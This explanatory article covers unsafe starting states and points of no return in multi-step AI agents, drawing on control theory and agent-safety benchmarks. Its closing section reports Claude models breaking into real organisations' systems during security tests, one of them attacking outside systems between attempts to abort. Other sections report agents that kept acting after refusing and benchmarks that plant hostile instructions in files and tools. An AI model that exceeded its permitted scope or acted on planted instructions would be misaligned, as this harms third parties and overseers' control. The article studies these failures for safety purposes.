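# Unsafe starting states in multi-step AI agents

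## What is an unsafe starting state?

An unsafe starting state is a situation from which a system will end in failure whatever it does next. Often nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. The idea comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, such as cars, aircraft and robots. It applies to AI agents because they now work through long tasks in many small steps. An agent that deletes a backup or uses up its budget early in a run can make failure unavoidable well before it produces any output that a reviewer would mark as wrong. One proposal for making agents safer is therefore to look for these situations and rely less on grading outputs one at a time.

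### The parts of an agent run

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a text that describes the task and what has happened so far. It then chooses an action, usually a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read a file, query a database or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or when the time or money runs out.

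The state at any step is everything that affects what can happen next. For an agent, this includes the environment (files, databases, running processes), the text in the model's context, stored memory, the agent's permissions, and the time or budget left. Two agents with identical files are in different states if only one still has the access rights to undo a mistake, and that difference may affect their outcomes.

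A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. The rule may be random. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) writes it as $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Because language models usually sample their outputs, the same agent can produce different trajectories from the same state.

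The failure set contains the states that count as failure in themselves, such as permanent data loss. People have to choose this set, and the right choice is not always obvious from the surroundings. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot controller that takes spoken additions to its failure set, because the robot cannot tell from the shape of a room that the owner doesn't want it to drive over an expensive rug.

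### The definition

A state is in the unavoidable-failure set if every allowed way of acting from it ends in the failure set, and in the safe set if at least one allowed way of acting avoids the failure set. Which states belong to each set depends on who may act and how.

In symbols, let $F$ be the failure set, and suppose for the moment that each action has one definite result, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The unavoidable-failure set is

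$$U = \{\, s_0 : \text{for every sequence } a_0, a_1, \dots \text{ there is a } t \ge 0 \text{ with } s_t \in F \,\}$$

and the safe set is everything else:

$$U^c = \{\, s_0 : \text{for some sequence } a_0, a_1, \dots \text{ we have } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

Since $t$ may be zero, $F$ is a subset of $U$. The states of most interest are those in $U$ but not in $F$, where failure is certain but has not yet happened.

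An agent that starts in a safe state may well fail, since "safe" means only that failure is avoidable. One successful run is enough to show that its starting state was safe, at least if luck played no part. Showing that a state is unsafe is much harder, because even after a hundred failed runs, some untried way of acting might have worked.

A trajectory is unsafe if it enters the failure set at any point, even briefly. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) states this rule for control systems. If publishing a private file counts as failure, an agent that publishes the file and takes it down a minute later has still failed.

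Whether a state is safe also depends on how far ahead one looks. In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) defines the safe set both for an unlimited future and for a fixed period $T$, and observes that the set can shrink but never grow as $T$ increases. So a state may be safe for the next ten steps but unsafe for the next hundred.

Real environments add chance events, such as a server timing out or a colleague editing the same file. Control theorists commonly treat such events as moves by an opponent. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, count a state as unsafe if, for every control signal, some disturbance brings the system into the failure set within the time horizon. Fatemi and colleagues use probabilities instead. They define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome has probability 1 whatever anyone does,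 and a "rescue" state as one from which a good outcome is reachable with probability 1. Many states fall between the two. An agent that can recover a file only through a server that fails one time in ten is not in a dead end, but its state is unsafe under Park and Tu's worst-case definition if the server's failure counts as a possible disturbance. Counts of unsafe states under the two definitions are therefore not interchangeable.

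The word "starting" can mislead. It does not mean the beginning of the task. A starting state is any state from which one begins to ask what can follow, including one in the middle of a run. Aubin's notes contain the reason this works: cut off the first part of a path and the remainder is itself a path, which starts from the state at the cut. It follows that a run cannot return from $U$ to safety. If a later state were safe, the actions leading to it, followed by the actions that keep it safe, would have avoided failure from the earlier state as well. The step at which a trajectory enters $U$ is therefore a point of no return. (Under the worst-case definition there is an exception, since a run may get back out if the worst does not happen.)

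### A car that cannot stop in time

A car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s every second. Full braking brings it to rest in 2.5 seconds, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 25 metres. The general formula gives the same answer:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

If the car is instead 20 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but no braking command can prevent a crash. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 m/s. To stop in time, the driver would have had to brake that hard at least five metres earlier.

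The state has to include speed as well as distance. At 17 m/s the same car, 20 metres from the same wall, would stop with about two metres to spare, but at 18 m/s it would hit the wall. A photograph of the car would therefore not show whether it was safe. Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* covers the general case and shows that the unsafe region grows with the square of the speed, while the obstacle stays the same size. At 40 m/s this car would need 100 metres to stop.

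LaValle also notes that the idea adds nothing for systems without momentum, because the unsafe region and the obstacle coincide exactly, and that the two almost coincide at very low speeds. An AI agent has no physical momentum, but the effects of its actions can continue after it acts. Suppose an agent has started a job that will erase a customer database in ten minutes. It lacks permission to cancel the job, and copying the data elsewhere would take an hour. All the records are still there and the agent's messages look normal, but no tool call available to it can save all the data.

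A robotics example falls between the car and the database. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down or turns the bag, but for a moment a camera would still show no sweets on the table. The unsafe region also doesn't have to resemble the failure it surrounds. In another of LaValle's examples, a small aeroplane flies into a cave of branching corridors where it may have no way to avoid a crash. The unsafe region then includes the whole interior of the cave and any position outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in.

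### Where the idea comes from

Several fields have their own name for this set or for its complement. The oldest version in this literature comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. According to Aubin et al. (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, Poincaré used "shadow" for the points of a region from which every path leaves the region in finite time. If the region is the set of all non-failure states, its shadow is $U$ without $F$.

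Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory around the set of safe states. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) was thinking of economies and other large social systems, where nobody can forecast well enough to pick the best path but people can still ask whether any path respects the constraints. When a system reaches the edge of what is permitted, its path ends unless its control changes or its constraints are relaxed. The safe set is called the viability kernel, and it contains every state from which at least one path stays within the constraints. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, gave an algorithm for finding it and noted that control theorists already used a related term, "controlled invariant sets", for regions that some control can keep a system inside. The viability kernel is the largest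 such region within the constraints.

Roboticists call an unsafe state an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined it as a state from which a robot eventually collides with a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. They applied the definition to a robot with limited sensors in a partly unknown place, to plan motions that always leave it a way to avoid an unexpected obstacle.

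The term "backward reachable set" comes from calculating the set by starting from the failure states and working backwards in time. It has two meanings. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* distinguishes the maximal set, from which some input leads to the target, from the minimal set, from which every input does. In one of Mitchell's examples, a point moves right at one unit per second and can also move up or down at the same rate. Suppose it is three units from a barrier that extends two units above and below its path. It hits the barrier if it goes straight on, so its state is in the maximal set. If it climbs at full speed, it is three units up when it reaches the barrier and passes over it, so its state is not in the minimal set. If the barrier extended four units each way, no input would avoid it, and the state would be in the minimal set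 too.

Only the minimal version corresponds to unavoidable failure. The maximal version would include almost any state in which an agent has permission to delete something important. Mitchell also distinguishes a reachable set, which concerns one exact moment, from a reachable tube, which covers every moment up to it. An input can carry a system into the failure set and out again before the chosen moment, and a calculation for that moment alone would miss the failure. Recent papers therefore mostly refer to the backward reachable tube.

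These strands of research describe nearly the same set of states. Mitchell (2008) listed viability kernels and the main equation-based approach to reachability as theoretically equivalent. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, used the control theorists' tools to compute the roboticists' set. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that, with no time limit, the states outside the backward reachable tube form the largest safe set that a controller can keep a system inside.

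"Dead end" is the term closest to AI. In automated planning, where a program searches for actions that lead to a goal, a dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Fatemi and colleagues took the concept from earlier work on how learning agents explore and applied it to intensive care, where it means that a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They do not count the death itself as a dead end, so their set of dead ends, like Poincaré's shadow, excludes the failure states. In their toy example, a grid with "life gates" and "death gates", an agent that enters a dead end may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a death gate. It still has to choose an action at each step, but none of its choices can change the outcome.

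### Failing at a task and causing harm

Planning and robotics define failure differently: a dead end in planning puts the goal out of reach, while an inevitable collision in robotics causes damage. LaValle describes a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a blind alley. The car is trapped, but it is outside the region of inevitable collision because it can stop and stay there forever without hitting anything. If it was making a delivery elsewhere, the trip has still failed. A coding agent with three minutes left is in a similar position if it must run a ten-minute set of tests before it can finish. It cannot complete the task, but it can stop and leave everything as it found it.

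*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for safety, where the target is a set of failures, and for "liveness", where the target is a goal the system should be able to reach. For an agent with a deadline, task failure is also an ordinary failure set, made up of the states in which the budget has run out before the work is finished.

A state can be unsafe under one definition of failure and safe under another. If an agent has queued an email that will expose customer records and cannot recall it, but then writes an excellent report, the run will pass a test that grades only the report. In other states, the agent can avoid either of two failures but not both, as when it can meet its deadline only by overwriting a colleague's work. The number of unrecoverable runs therefore means little without a list of the outcomes that counted as failures.

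LaValle's definition doesn't count ending the plan as a way to escape a collision, because a car keeps moving after its planner stops calculating. Similarly, if the agent with the deletion job exits after five minutes, its log ends with the database intact, but the job still erases the data five minutes later.

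## Why judge the state instead of the single output?

Developers usually check agents one output at a time. A filter, often a second language model, reads a message or a proposed tool call and passes or blocks it. The first reason to judge states instead is that such a filter would miss some harms even if it never misread an output.

### Steps that each pass inspection

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly report. The agent reads the file, writes the summary and emails it to a client outside the company. The analyst is allowed to read the report, summaries are routine, and the agent emails clients every day, so no step looks wrong on its own, but together they leak confidential information. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the same three steps to introduce a method for predicting violations from logs.

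*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) includes a test based on a similar case. A user asks the agent to read an overview cleared for partners, then an internal financial report, and then to send a combined summary to an outside partner. The rules on who may see each document are in company records, not in the files' text. The paper's checking program, Sentinel, keeps a list of every document the agent has read. When the agent tries to send something, Sentinel copies its map of the company's people and documents, adds a link from each listed document to the recipient, and tests the copy against seven rules. The link from the financial report to an outsider breaks a rule, so Sentinel blocks the email. If the agent had never opened that report, Sentinel would have let the same email through.

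The quantity that matters can also be a running total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first documents show $210,000, so the account passes the check. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which another step records correctly. No step repeats the check, and the system sends out a quote on an account with $285,000 of losses. This is a constructed example, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen, but it shows why a more accurate filter on single steps would not help, since no step had both the rule and the final total.

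### The same action in different states

If a manager had approved the disclosure, the analyst's email would have been harmless. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding example in which resetting a database is routine during development but catastrophic in production. The study ran 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. In 241 of the tasks, the request was reasonable, but a README file, code comment or configuration file showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. Models caused harm in 82.5% of runs on these tasks, compared with 70.1% when an attacker had hidden instructions in the project, excluding runs in which they were incapable or refused needlessly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, had unsafe rates of about 1% or less on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests, but they caused harm in 54.7% and 63.9% of runs here.

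To isolate the effect of state, *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 100 rule-breaking runs with a harmless run that ended in the same action but differed in, for example, whether someone had given a required approval. A language model that received only the final action caught 9% of the violations. With the run's history and the relevant records, the same model caught 96% of the violations and passed 94% of the harmless runs.

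The 9% is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no individual action revealed the violation, so it does not measure how common such cases are. Their four-week audit of a company's marketing agent is more informative on that point, because they did not build its workflow for the test. In that audit, information about the state raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points. Access to the history was not enough, however. In the main test, a guard that applied rules to the earlier steps, without working out facts such as who had approved what, missed 92% of the state-dependent violations.

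### What a block leaves in place

A filter that blocks an action prevents that action's effects, but it does not undo the effects of earlier actions. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, gives the agent feedback after a block and lets it propose another action from the same state, up to three proposals in total. This works well if the state is safe. But in the previous section's example, where the agent cannot cancel a deletion job, a filter could reject every proposal for ten minutes and the job would still delete the database.

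Refusal has the same weakness. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Some unsafe states need to be repaired. In *$S^3$* (2026), a household agent spills water meant for a plant onto an electrical appliance. Blocking the next pour would leave the appliance wet, so a guard agent switches the appliance off and removes the water.

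Agents also refuse too late, or refuse and carry on. Hu and colleagues found that in 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs, the model recognised the danger only after the harm had occurred. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that some agents refused a malicious request but later began inspecting files or changing things. The refusal was only text, and the software kept prompting the model for its next action.

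### Evidence that some steps matter more

If danger lies in the state, actions that change the environment should matter more than actions that only gather information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the coding benchmark of the same name) tested this on τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. It classed actions that change the environment, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking, as "mutating" and actions that only look something up as "non-mutating". Mutating actions made up 14–18% of all steps.

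For each run, they took the difference between its number of mutating actions and the number in a successful reference run, ignoring the sign. They did the same for non-mutating actions and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{\text{mut}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{non}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and the two $d$ terms are the differences. Each extra or missing mutating action multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta_1}$, the odds ratio.

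| Model | Tasks | Odds ratio, mutating | Odds ratio, non-mutating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |

An odds ratio of 0.04 means that one mismatch would cut the odds of success by 96%. A run with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1, and one mismatch would reduce them to 0.16 to 1, or a chance of about 14%.

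These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The regression counts actions but ignores their content, so it treats a refund to the wrong customer the same as a refund to the right one. τ-Bench also scores a run largely by comparing the final database with the expected one, so an extra or missing change lowers the score almost by definition. And some mutating actions are reversible, since an agent can often cancel a mistaken booking.

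The split also misplaces the danger in the email example. Reading the confidential report is non-mutating, but it puts the report's contents into the agent's context, which is part of the state. The split is more useful as an easy way to decide where to put checks. When Cuadron and colleagues made Qwen3-Thinking ask a simulated user for confirmation before each mutating action, its success rate on a corrected version of the airline tasks rose from 58% to about 69%. Adding a reminder of the rules raised it to about 79%. On the corrected retail tasks, combining the two measures worked slightly worse than using either alone.

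In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) looked at where signs of trouble appear during a run. They made 328 cases from 76 office tasks by planting malicious content in a message, file, web page, add-on skill, memory or tool. They ran five models on these cases in four kinds of agent software, making 6,560 runs. Of these, 4,461 were unsafe, meaning that the agent attempted something prohibited or caused a prohibited effect. In 4,344 (97%) of the unsafe runs, the agent still completed the task. A reviewer who checked only whether the requested document was there and met its requirements would have passed these runs.

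Zhou and colleagues also sorted the evidence into seven stages, from reading the input to delivering the result, and found evidence at two or more stages in 4,360 of the unsafe runs. By subtraction, at least 4,243 of those runs still completed the task. A rule-based program assigned the stages without a blinded human check, and the team treats the counts as descriptive only. The counts do not show that early trouble caused later trouble or that any run had passed a point of no return. They are good evidence against grading only the finished work, but a filter on every tool call might have caught many of these runs.

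### Unsafe actions and unsafe states

There is also a theoretical objection that it may make no difference whether a checker judges states or actions. An action is unsafe exactly when it can lead from the safe set into the unavoidable-failure set, so anyone who knows the dangerous states can work out the dangerous actions, and vice versa.

To see this, suppose again that each action has one definite result, $f(s,a)$. Let $A(s)$ be the actions allowed in state $s$, and let $B(s)$ be those that lead into the unavoidable-failure set $U$:

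$$B(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) : f(s,a) \in U \,\}$$

This gives the actions from the states. Now suppose that someone knows only the failure set $F$ and the list $B(s)$ for every state. Take a state $s$ outside $F$. If every allowed action is on its list, failure follows whatever the agent does, so $s$ is in $U$. If some action is not on the list, it leads to a safe state, so $s$ is safe too. Therefore

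$$U = F \cup \{\, s : B(s) = A(s) \,\}$$

If chance or an opponent can affect the result, $B(s)$ should contain every action with at least one possible result in $U$. The same reasoning then works for the worst-case definition, as long as the agent can see each result before it acts again.

Fatemi and colleagues proved a probabilistic version in their work on intensive care. For each state and treatment, they define the lowest probability of death that any later course of treatment could achieve. This probability equals 1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to a dead end or immediate death, and a state is a dead end exactly when the probability equals 1 for every treatment. When the outcome is less certain, they limit how often a policy may choose the treatment. For example, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, the policy should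 choose it no more than 20% of the time.

Engineers use the equivalence to build shields, filters that permit only certain actions in each state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the states from which a system can stay safe, then derive the permitted actions from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) covers agents that cannot tell exactly which state they are in. Its shield permits an action only if the agent could still stay safe whatever it might observe next.

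So a perfect check on actions would already contain a perfect account of the states. Real checks differ in how much of the situation they take into account and how far ahead they predict. In the email example, the agent can still decide not to send the email after it has read and summarised the report, so its state is safe by the strict definition. Sending the email is the first unsafe action, and a checker with access to the history could stop the leak then. The earlier state would be in $U$ only if the leak were already unavoidable, for example because a scheduled job that the agent could not stop was about to email everything in the folder to the client. The example therefore supports the claim that safety depends on the state, but not the stronger claim that failure becomes unavoidable before any bad output appears.

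### What the state description adds

Even so, one practical advantage of describing the state is that a single rule can cover many actions. An agent can destroy a database with a delete command, a faulty update or a script with an innocent name. A list of forbidden commands needs an entry for each, but a single rule requiring that a usable copy always remains could cover all three. Sentinel, for example, translates sending an email, sharing a file and forwarding a thread into the same kind of link and applies the same rules to them. However, someone has to write that translation for every tool, and it would be much harder to write for arbitrary code.

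The state description also covers danger present before the agent acts. An agent may take over from a colleague, or from another agent, after the point of no return. Grading its actions would then blame it for a situation it inherited. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) reports violations that existed at the start separately from those the agent adds. On a task that starts with violations, the agent passes the paper's safety check if it does not make things worse.

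Reuse across agents is a limited advantage of judging states. The set $U$ depends on the environment, the allowed actions and the definition of failure, not on the model, so a company that replaces its model but keeps the same tools and permissions could keep its list of unsafe states. By the equivalence, a complete list of unsafe actions would be just as reusable. In practice, though, people train output filters on examples, and a new model may do the same damage with commands that none of the examples contain.

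### Where judging outputs works better

Sometimes the output itself is the harm, as when a model writes usable instructions for making a nerve agent and the wrong person reads them. We could define a failure state in which that person has the text, but there would usually be no earlier state worth looking for. This resembles the systems without momentum in the previous section, where the unsafe region is no larger than the obstacle.

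A check on the environment can miss such harms. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) graded runs both with scripts that inspected the final files, databases and websites and with a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions. Among runs by OpenAI's o3-mini that reached a risky point, the scripts marked 32% as unsafe and the language model marked 73%. The scripts could not recognise harmful content or failed attempts. A failed attempt may leave the environment intact, but it is still a reason not to trust the agent with the next task. The language model also missed some harms. In 15% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, it marked a run as safe even though a script had found a concrete unsafe effect.

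Outputs are also easier to observe because they are already in the log, while the facts that determine the state may be scattered across several systems or not recorded at all. Sentinel classified 93.0% of Wu and Gong's test runs correctly, against 68.8% for a filter that checked only content, but Sentinel had a complete map of the imaginary company's contacts and documents. A real company would have to build such a map and keep it current.

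States are harder to label than single outputs, though how much harder depends on the question. Two people independently labelled Cong and colleagues' runs and agreed closely on which ones broke the rules (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they only had to decide whether an action broke a rule in a given situation. To label a state as unavoidably unsafe, they would have had to establish that every possible way of continuing was unsafe.

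Judging the state can also make it harder to tell which step was at fault. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer must escalate any case with three or more exceptions. A case starts with four. One step merges two entries and another reclassifies one as minor, and each lowers the count by one. Whichever step runs second takes the count from three to two and cancels the escalation. A record of states can show when that happened, but it gives a developer little reason to correct one step instead of the other.

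## Unavoidable for which agent, and with what help?

Saying that an agent "could not avoid failure" from a given state can mean that this particular agent fails, that any agent with the same tools would fail, or that failure follows even with outside help. A state can be unsafe in one of these senses and safe in another.

### One database, three readings

Suppose an agent maintains a company's production database, and the failure set contains the states in which the data is lost for good. The only backup expires at a fixed time, and restoring it takes two hours and must finish before then. The agent can drop tables and restore backups, but only a human operator can postpone a backup's expiry.

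In state A, the tables are intact. In state B, the agent has dropped the tables and the backup expires in three hours. In state C, the data is lost. State D is like B, except that the backup expires in one hour.

Write $\text{fail}(s, \pi, h)$ if a run from state $s$ enters the failure set when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and outsiders give help $h$. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of the agent in question, $\Pi$ the set of all policies that use only its tools and permissions, and $H$ the kinds of help on offer, including no help at all, written $0$. The three readings are then:

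$$U_{\text{this}} = \{\, s : \text{fail}(s, \pi_0, 0) \,\}$$

$$U_{\text{any}} = \{\, s : \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,\ \text{fail}(s, \pi, 0) \,\}$$

$$U_{\text{help}} = \{\, s : \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } h \in H,\ \text{fail}(s, \pi, h) \,\}$$

The more ways there are to avoid failure, the fewer states make it unavoidable, so the sets nest:

$$F \subseteq U_{\text{help}} \subseteq U_{\text{any}} \subseteq U_{\text{this}}$$

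The unavoidable-failure set $U$ of the earlier sections is $U_{\text{any}}$. For an agent that never restores backups, the example works out as follows.

| State | This agent | Any agent with these tools | Any agent, with an operator who can extend the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tables intact | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| B: tables dropped, 3 hours left | Fails | Safe | Safe |
| D: tables dropped, 1 hour left | Fails | Fails | Safe |
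| C: data lost | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the first row, we assume this agent leaves intact tables alone. If it always drops them, A is in $U_{\text{this}}$ too. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, every failed run starts in $U_{\text{this}}$, because the same agent starting from the same state always reaches the same outcome. The point of no return defined by $U_{\text{this}}$ is then always the start of the run, so locating it gives a developer no useful information.

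The other two readings give more useful answers. An agent in B can wait up to one hour and still save the data. If it waits longer, no agent with its tools can save the data, and after two hours it is in D. If an operator can extend the backup instantly, the data can still be saved until the backup expires, three hours after B.

The readings also require different fixes. A company can deal with B by retraining or replacing the agent, but for D it needs to give the agent another tool or keep someone on call.

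Researchers also have to state whether they treat people as help or as part of the environment. The operator saves D only by responding within the hour and extending the backup by at least one more hour. If nobody is on call that night, D is unsafe on all three readings. If the agent has a messaging tool and the operator always answers within minutes, any agent with these tools can ask for an extension, so D is safe even on the second reading.

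Some failures are unavoidable no matter what help the agent gets. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, has a category for requests whose constraints could not all hold in any possible world. The category excludes requests that only override a usual policy, because an agent can still carry those out.

### The safe-stop problem

Most agents can end a run at any time, which can leave this approach with nothing to search for. Suppose the agent can stop in every state outside $F$, and failure never follows a stop. Then stopping immediately avoids failure from all of these states, so $U_{\text{any}} = F$, and there are no states in which harm is unavoidable but has not happened yet.

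In the database example, stopping is harmless in A. In B, stopping looks like the most cautious action, but the backup still expires three hours later and the data is lost. B is not in $U_{\text{any}}$, because restoring the backup works. In D, the data is lost whether or not the agent stops. Harm can be unavoidable ahead of time only if the agent cannot stop, or if something carries on after it stops, such as a timer, a running job or another person.

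Engineers can change both conditions. If the company's software froze all pending deletions at the end of every run, stopping would be harmless in B and D, and someone could restore the backup the next morning.

A harmless stop still leaves the task unfinished, and it doesn't help an agent that never uses it. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks with a required capability removed, so the right response was to notice and stop. The agents wrongly carried on in 54.6% of cases on average, and in 17.5% when several agents worked together. Where a safe stop is available, agents in general could avoid harm from such states, but harm could still be likely with the agents tested.

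### Failure by chance

In practice, most states lead to failure with some probability between 0 and 1. Let $p(s, \pi, h, T)$ be the probability that a run from $s$ enters the failure set within time $T$. For a chosen threshold $\theta$, the state is unsafe for this agent if

$$p(s, \pi_0, 0, T) \ge \theta$$

It is unsafe for any agent with these tools if even the best policy does no better than the threshold:

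$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} p(s, \pi, 0, T) \ge \theta$$

The third reading also takes the minimum over $h$. Setting $\theta = 1$ gives the case where failure is certain. The sets still nest if all three use the same threshold and time horizon.

Suppose a restore works 90% of the time. B leaves time for only one attempt, so even the best agent has a 10% chance of losing the data. Four hours would leave time for two attempts, and if their failures were independent, the risk would fall to 1%. At a threshold of 5%, B is unsafe but the four-hour state is safe. Raising the threshold to 50% would make both count as safe.

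If the horizon is too short, such as 30 minutes, even D counts as safe, because the backup will not expire in that time. A horizon can also be too long. If even the best agent has a 1% chance of losing the data on any given day, the chance of losing it is about 97% over a year and 100% over an unlimited period. Every state, including A, would then count as unsafe.

A few runs may not be enough to tell which side of a declared threshold a state falls on. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeated business tasks, such as correcting a contract price, and counted the runs that did damage. One task had damage in 4 of 32 runs, although the results list all 32 as passes. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3.5% to 29.0%. The task's starting state is therefore unsafe at a threshold of 1% and safe at 50%, but there are too few runs to classify it at 20%. Most of the other tasks had no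 damage in eight runs, which is still compatible with a true rate as high as 36.9%.

### Security tests with a live internet connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case in which the test setup was faulty before the agent acted. The company was testing whether its Claude models could break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. Models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents, which comprised seven runs.

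If failure means unauthorised access, an agent could have avoided it in this setup by keeping to the assigned target or reporting that it couldn't reach that target. The setup may still have made failure very likely for these models. Anthropic tested this by restarting them from points in the original runs, with another model simulating the results of their tool calls.

An internal research model had broken into an outside system but stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company. When it was restarted from that moment and followed for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further block of ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped after 13 blocks, or 130 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer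 to the truth, so the probability of failure over a longer run is unknown.

A small amount of help changed the outcome. Anthropic added an instruction that let the same model abandon the task without penalty if the environment had broken down. When the model was restarted from the point where it found that its assigned target had gone offline, it gave up within four turns in every continuation. When it was restarted from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of continuations.

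Another model, Claude Mythos 5, stopped in 90% of continuations when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, left the real target alone in every continuation once given a note that access was prohibited. The replies were simulated and the grading was automated, but the differences are large and suggest that harm was avoidable with modest outside help even quite late in the runs.

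The fourth incident is an example of the safe-stop problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the task impossible. The model tried to use the abort command, but another configuration error had disabled it. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked systems outside the test, until its token budget ran out. Task failure was unavoidable, but the model could have avoided harming outsiders by spending the rest of its budget on harmless commands. A working abort command might well have prevented the incident.

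The likelihood of harm also depended on the model. Anthropic built a simulated version of the tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. At a threshold of 50%, the scenario is unsafe only for Mythos 5, but at 10% it is unsafe for all four models. The rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the program running the scenario was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

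Anthropic's view of the cause changed between its two accounts. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. By September, the company had concluded that the models read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool results from its run one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions.

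The July account emphasizes the starting state and the September account emphasizes the policy, but both factors contributed to the incidents. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated machines would have prevented them. With the machines connected, some of these models were likely to fail, but an agent with the same tools could have avoided failure.

### Benchmark tasks that nobody can pass

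Benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks developers use to compare models, contain unsafe starting states of a more mundane kind. If a task's grading is broken, every agent fails however well it does the task. The failure is only a bad score, but developers may take it as evidence of what AI cannot do.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks, automatically graded with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name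 fails.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed it had recalled the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes. So whether "any agent with these tools" can pass depends on the agent's knowledge as well as its tools.

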